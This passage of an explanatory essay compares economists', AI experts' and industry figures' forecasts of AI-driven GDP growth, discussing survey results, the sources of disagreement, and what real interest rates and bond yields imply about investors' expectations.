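Allowing for all three scenarios, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. That is close to the recent rate but higher than most official forecasts, which are near 2 percent for the first period and lower for the second. Because an ageing population slows growth, a forecast of unchanged growth includes some boost from AI.

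The rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, so its effects should show more clearly in the forecasts for the late 2040s.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Overall | Rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

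The typical respondent saw a one in ten chance of growth below the range and the same chance of growth above it. When Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the combined forecast gave a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent. Even at the median growth rate for the rapid scenario, the economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast.

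### How the past enters the forecasts

In their written reasons, economists relied heavily on history, citing past growth rates, slow adoption and "longstanding patterns in how general-purpose technologies affect the economy". Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues report that several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars and falling immigration. One respondent thought rapid progress could bring much faster growth but expected "costly retooling" and "brittle deployment in complex domains".

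The economists also expected AI to spread slowly. They estimated that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. In the rapid scenario, in which AI is better than people at most work by 2030 and no more expensive, they expected 24 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. Even in 2050, people would still do more than a third of their work without AI.

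Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. Computers noticeably raised productivity within thirty years of the microprocessor's invention, and people have taken up AI faster. Economists still forecast modest growth for the late 2040s partly because they expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, while output per hour grows by 4 percent a year. Even that 4 percent is far below what growth models predict for an economy in which cheap machines can do nearly everything.

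The survey may also have lowered the forecasts by showing respondents charts of past data next to the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have tied answers too closely to history. The 20% of respondents who forecast the fastest growth tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead.

### What has changed since

Later surveys suggest that expectations about AI have risen, but they provide little information about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run Karger and colleagues' survey, also questions a separate panel of experts every month. In February 2026, that panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

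In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts saw a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10, making it more important than electricity.

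EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that by October, about 80 percent of each group in an institute survey still expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Neither survey asked for new GDP forecasts, so it is unclear whether economists would still answer 2.5 percent.

The Financial Times did ask about growth that month, but without numbers. Huxiu reported that 54 percent of the 94 economists surveyed expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. An economist who expected AI to add half a percentage point to growth could choose the same answer as one who expected it to add five.

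### Forecasts from AI developers

Tom Cunningham, who later led METR's work on self-sustaining acceleration, compiled forecasts of AI's effect on growth. Almost all the economists he included expected AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while people close to the AI industry expected much more, in some cases as much as 30, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

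More recent statements are similar. Moll and Imas, who expect growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI could raise it to 10 to 15 percent. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in an essay that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in ten years would require growth of only 15 percent a year.

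Some industry forecasts are less extreme than they sound. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, and called the idea outlandish. GDP was about $31 trillion at the end of 2025, so reaching that level would take growth of 7 or 8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, thinks AI could double US growth to 4 percent in 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median forecast for that year is 2.4 percent. Musk's prediction is one of the few that anyone can check soon.

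Not every high number in such lists is a prediction. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, includes 30 percent growth from Epoch AI's GATE model, but he also quotes the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, who doesn't personally expect the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Other forecasts fall between the two camps. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

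AI developers have an interest in high forecasts, which help them raise money. They also see new systems before anyone else does, and their recent forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. But these forecasts were about what AI can do, and nobody yet has a record of predicting how very capable AI affects GDP. Working at an AI company also gives little insight into how quickly hospitals or builders will change how they work.

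### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham thought that the gap between the two groups came mainly from different expectations about AI, rather than different economics. The economist Anton Korinek's forecasts illustrate this, because his assumptions about AI varied much more than his economics did. In 2023, he and two co-authors suggested that AI could add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. His 2024 model with Donghyun Suh gives growth of 18 percent if machines can do everything within twenty years. In his modest scenario for 2030, AI adds less than half a point.

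Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their own respondents and came to the opposite conclusion. They had to separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI is from disagreement about how much it would raise growth, because both can produce the same overall forecasts. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all expect 2 percent growth without rapid AI. Ana and Ben both expect 4 percent with it, but Ana gives it a 10 percent chance and Ben a 50 percent chance, so their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent. Carla and Dev both give it a 10 percent chance, but Carla expects 4 percent growth if it arrives and Dev expects 12, so their overall forecasts are also 2.2 and 3.0 percent.

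Because Karger and colleagues had asked for both the probabilities and the growth rates, they could separate the two. They measured how widely economists' possible values for growth in 2025–2029 were spread and divided the total by cause:

- 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty.
- 16 percent came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario.
- 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was.

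The last figure is tiny partly because most economists expect rapid AI to have little effect on growth. The middle half of them gave rapid AI a probability between 7 and 20 percent, and economists' growth forecasts are only about one percentage point higher if it happens. Raising the probability from 7 to 20 percent therefore raises an overall forecast by little more than 0.1 points. If they all expected 30 percent growth under rapid AI, the same change would raise the forecast by more than 3 points, and disagreement about the probability would matter much more.

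The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17 to 60 percent. The calculation therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues add that two people could both choose the rapid scenario and still imagine somewhat different AI.

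Even so, the survey is better evidence about this question than a list of published forecasts. Forecasters make different assumptions about how capable AI will be, so their published forecasts can't show what a cautious economist would predict if AI became as capable as Amodei expects. Karger and colleagues asked something close to that, and the median answer was 3.5 percent growth. If one person predicts 3.5 percent growth and another predicts 30 percent, and both assume AI that outperforms people at most work, they disagree largely about economics. Cunningham is still right that many low forecasts assume weak AI. The survey included only 27 people from the AI industry, so it can't explain why the most optimistic insiders expect so much more growth than everyone else.

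Surveys of the public can imply different growth rates depending on what they ask. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast GDP growth directly, and the public's median for 2025–2029 was 2.4 percent. Korinek and colleagues instead asked US adults what they expected from AI, and the median answers matched the "substantial" scenario in their model, in which growth passes 5 percent by 2030. The surveys questioned different people at different times, but the gap may also arise because people don't connect what they expect of AI with what they expect of the economy.

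AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three questions: whether AI can do hard tasks that depend on context, whether institutions slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. The third question involves both AI and economics, because the answer depends partly on AI's abilities and partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

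Asterisk's article offers another explanation, that people begin with different beliefs and neither side has strong enough evidence to change them. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25 percent. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with prizes for understanding each other, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a later project, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge.

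Suppose new evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 5 percent chance should raise that to about 10 percent, and someone who gave it a 25 percent chance should raise that to 40 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore respond correctly to the same facts and still disagree widely. Someone who starts from 150 years of growth near 2 percent would need much stronger evidence than an impressive new AI model to consider explosive growth likely.

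### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations might be more reliable than survey answers. In their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that these expectations should show up in real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher rates.

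Suppose someone spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $102,000 next year. An extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much, and, all else equal, she values a dollar now 1 percent more than a dollar in a year. She will lend at a real interest rate of about 3 percent (1.02 × 1.01 ≈ 1.03). If she expects to spend $130,000 next year, she will want about 31 percent (1.30 × 1.01 ≈ 1.31).

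Fear of disaster also raises interest rates. A lender who thought there was a 5 percent chance each year that AI would kill everyone would want more than 8 percent interest, even with ordinary growth, because she might not live to be repaid. Chow and his co-authors therefore took the low long-term rates of the time as evidence that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within thirty years. They also found that real rates had tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

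Low rates are much weaker evidence against a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors like the lender above think growth will either stay at 2 percent for thirty years or jump to 30 percent after ten years. The table shows the real interest rate they would want on a thirty-year bond.

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
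| 50% | 5.4% |
| Certain | 21% |

If growth is explosive, everyone will be so rich that the payment from a thirty-year bond is worth almost nothing to them. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10 percent, which raises its annual yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide an effect that small. Low interest rates show that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are consistent with Davidson's estimate of a 10 percent chance by 2100.

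In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 to see whether investors' expectations had changed. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields on both government and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

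The sample of releases was small, and other news also moved bond prices in those weeks. Investors react only to surprises, so an impressive model can lower yields if they expected a better one. The releases also came well before the models of 2026, so the result can't show what investors think now.

Bond prices may also fail to reflect investors' beliefs for more general reasons. An investor who is sure that growth will explode could bet on it by borrowing at today's long-term rates, but might run out of money before growth took off. The reward would also come when the investor was already rich, or when nobody was left alive. People with unusual beliefs may therefore have little effect on prices.

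The argument also assumes that the people who buy bonds will share in the growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers get almost none of the extra output. Workers who expected that outcome might save more in case they lost their jobs, which would push interest rates down. Falling yields after AI releases could then be consistent with expectations of faster growth.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but it should also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. An AI company's shares can also rise because investors expect it to take business from other firms, even if they don't expect the economy to grow faster.
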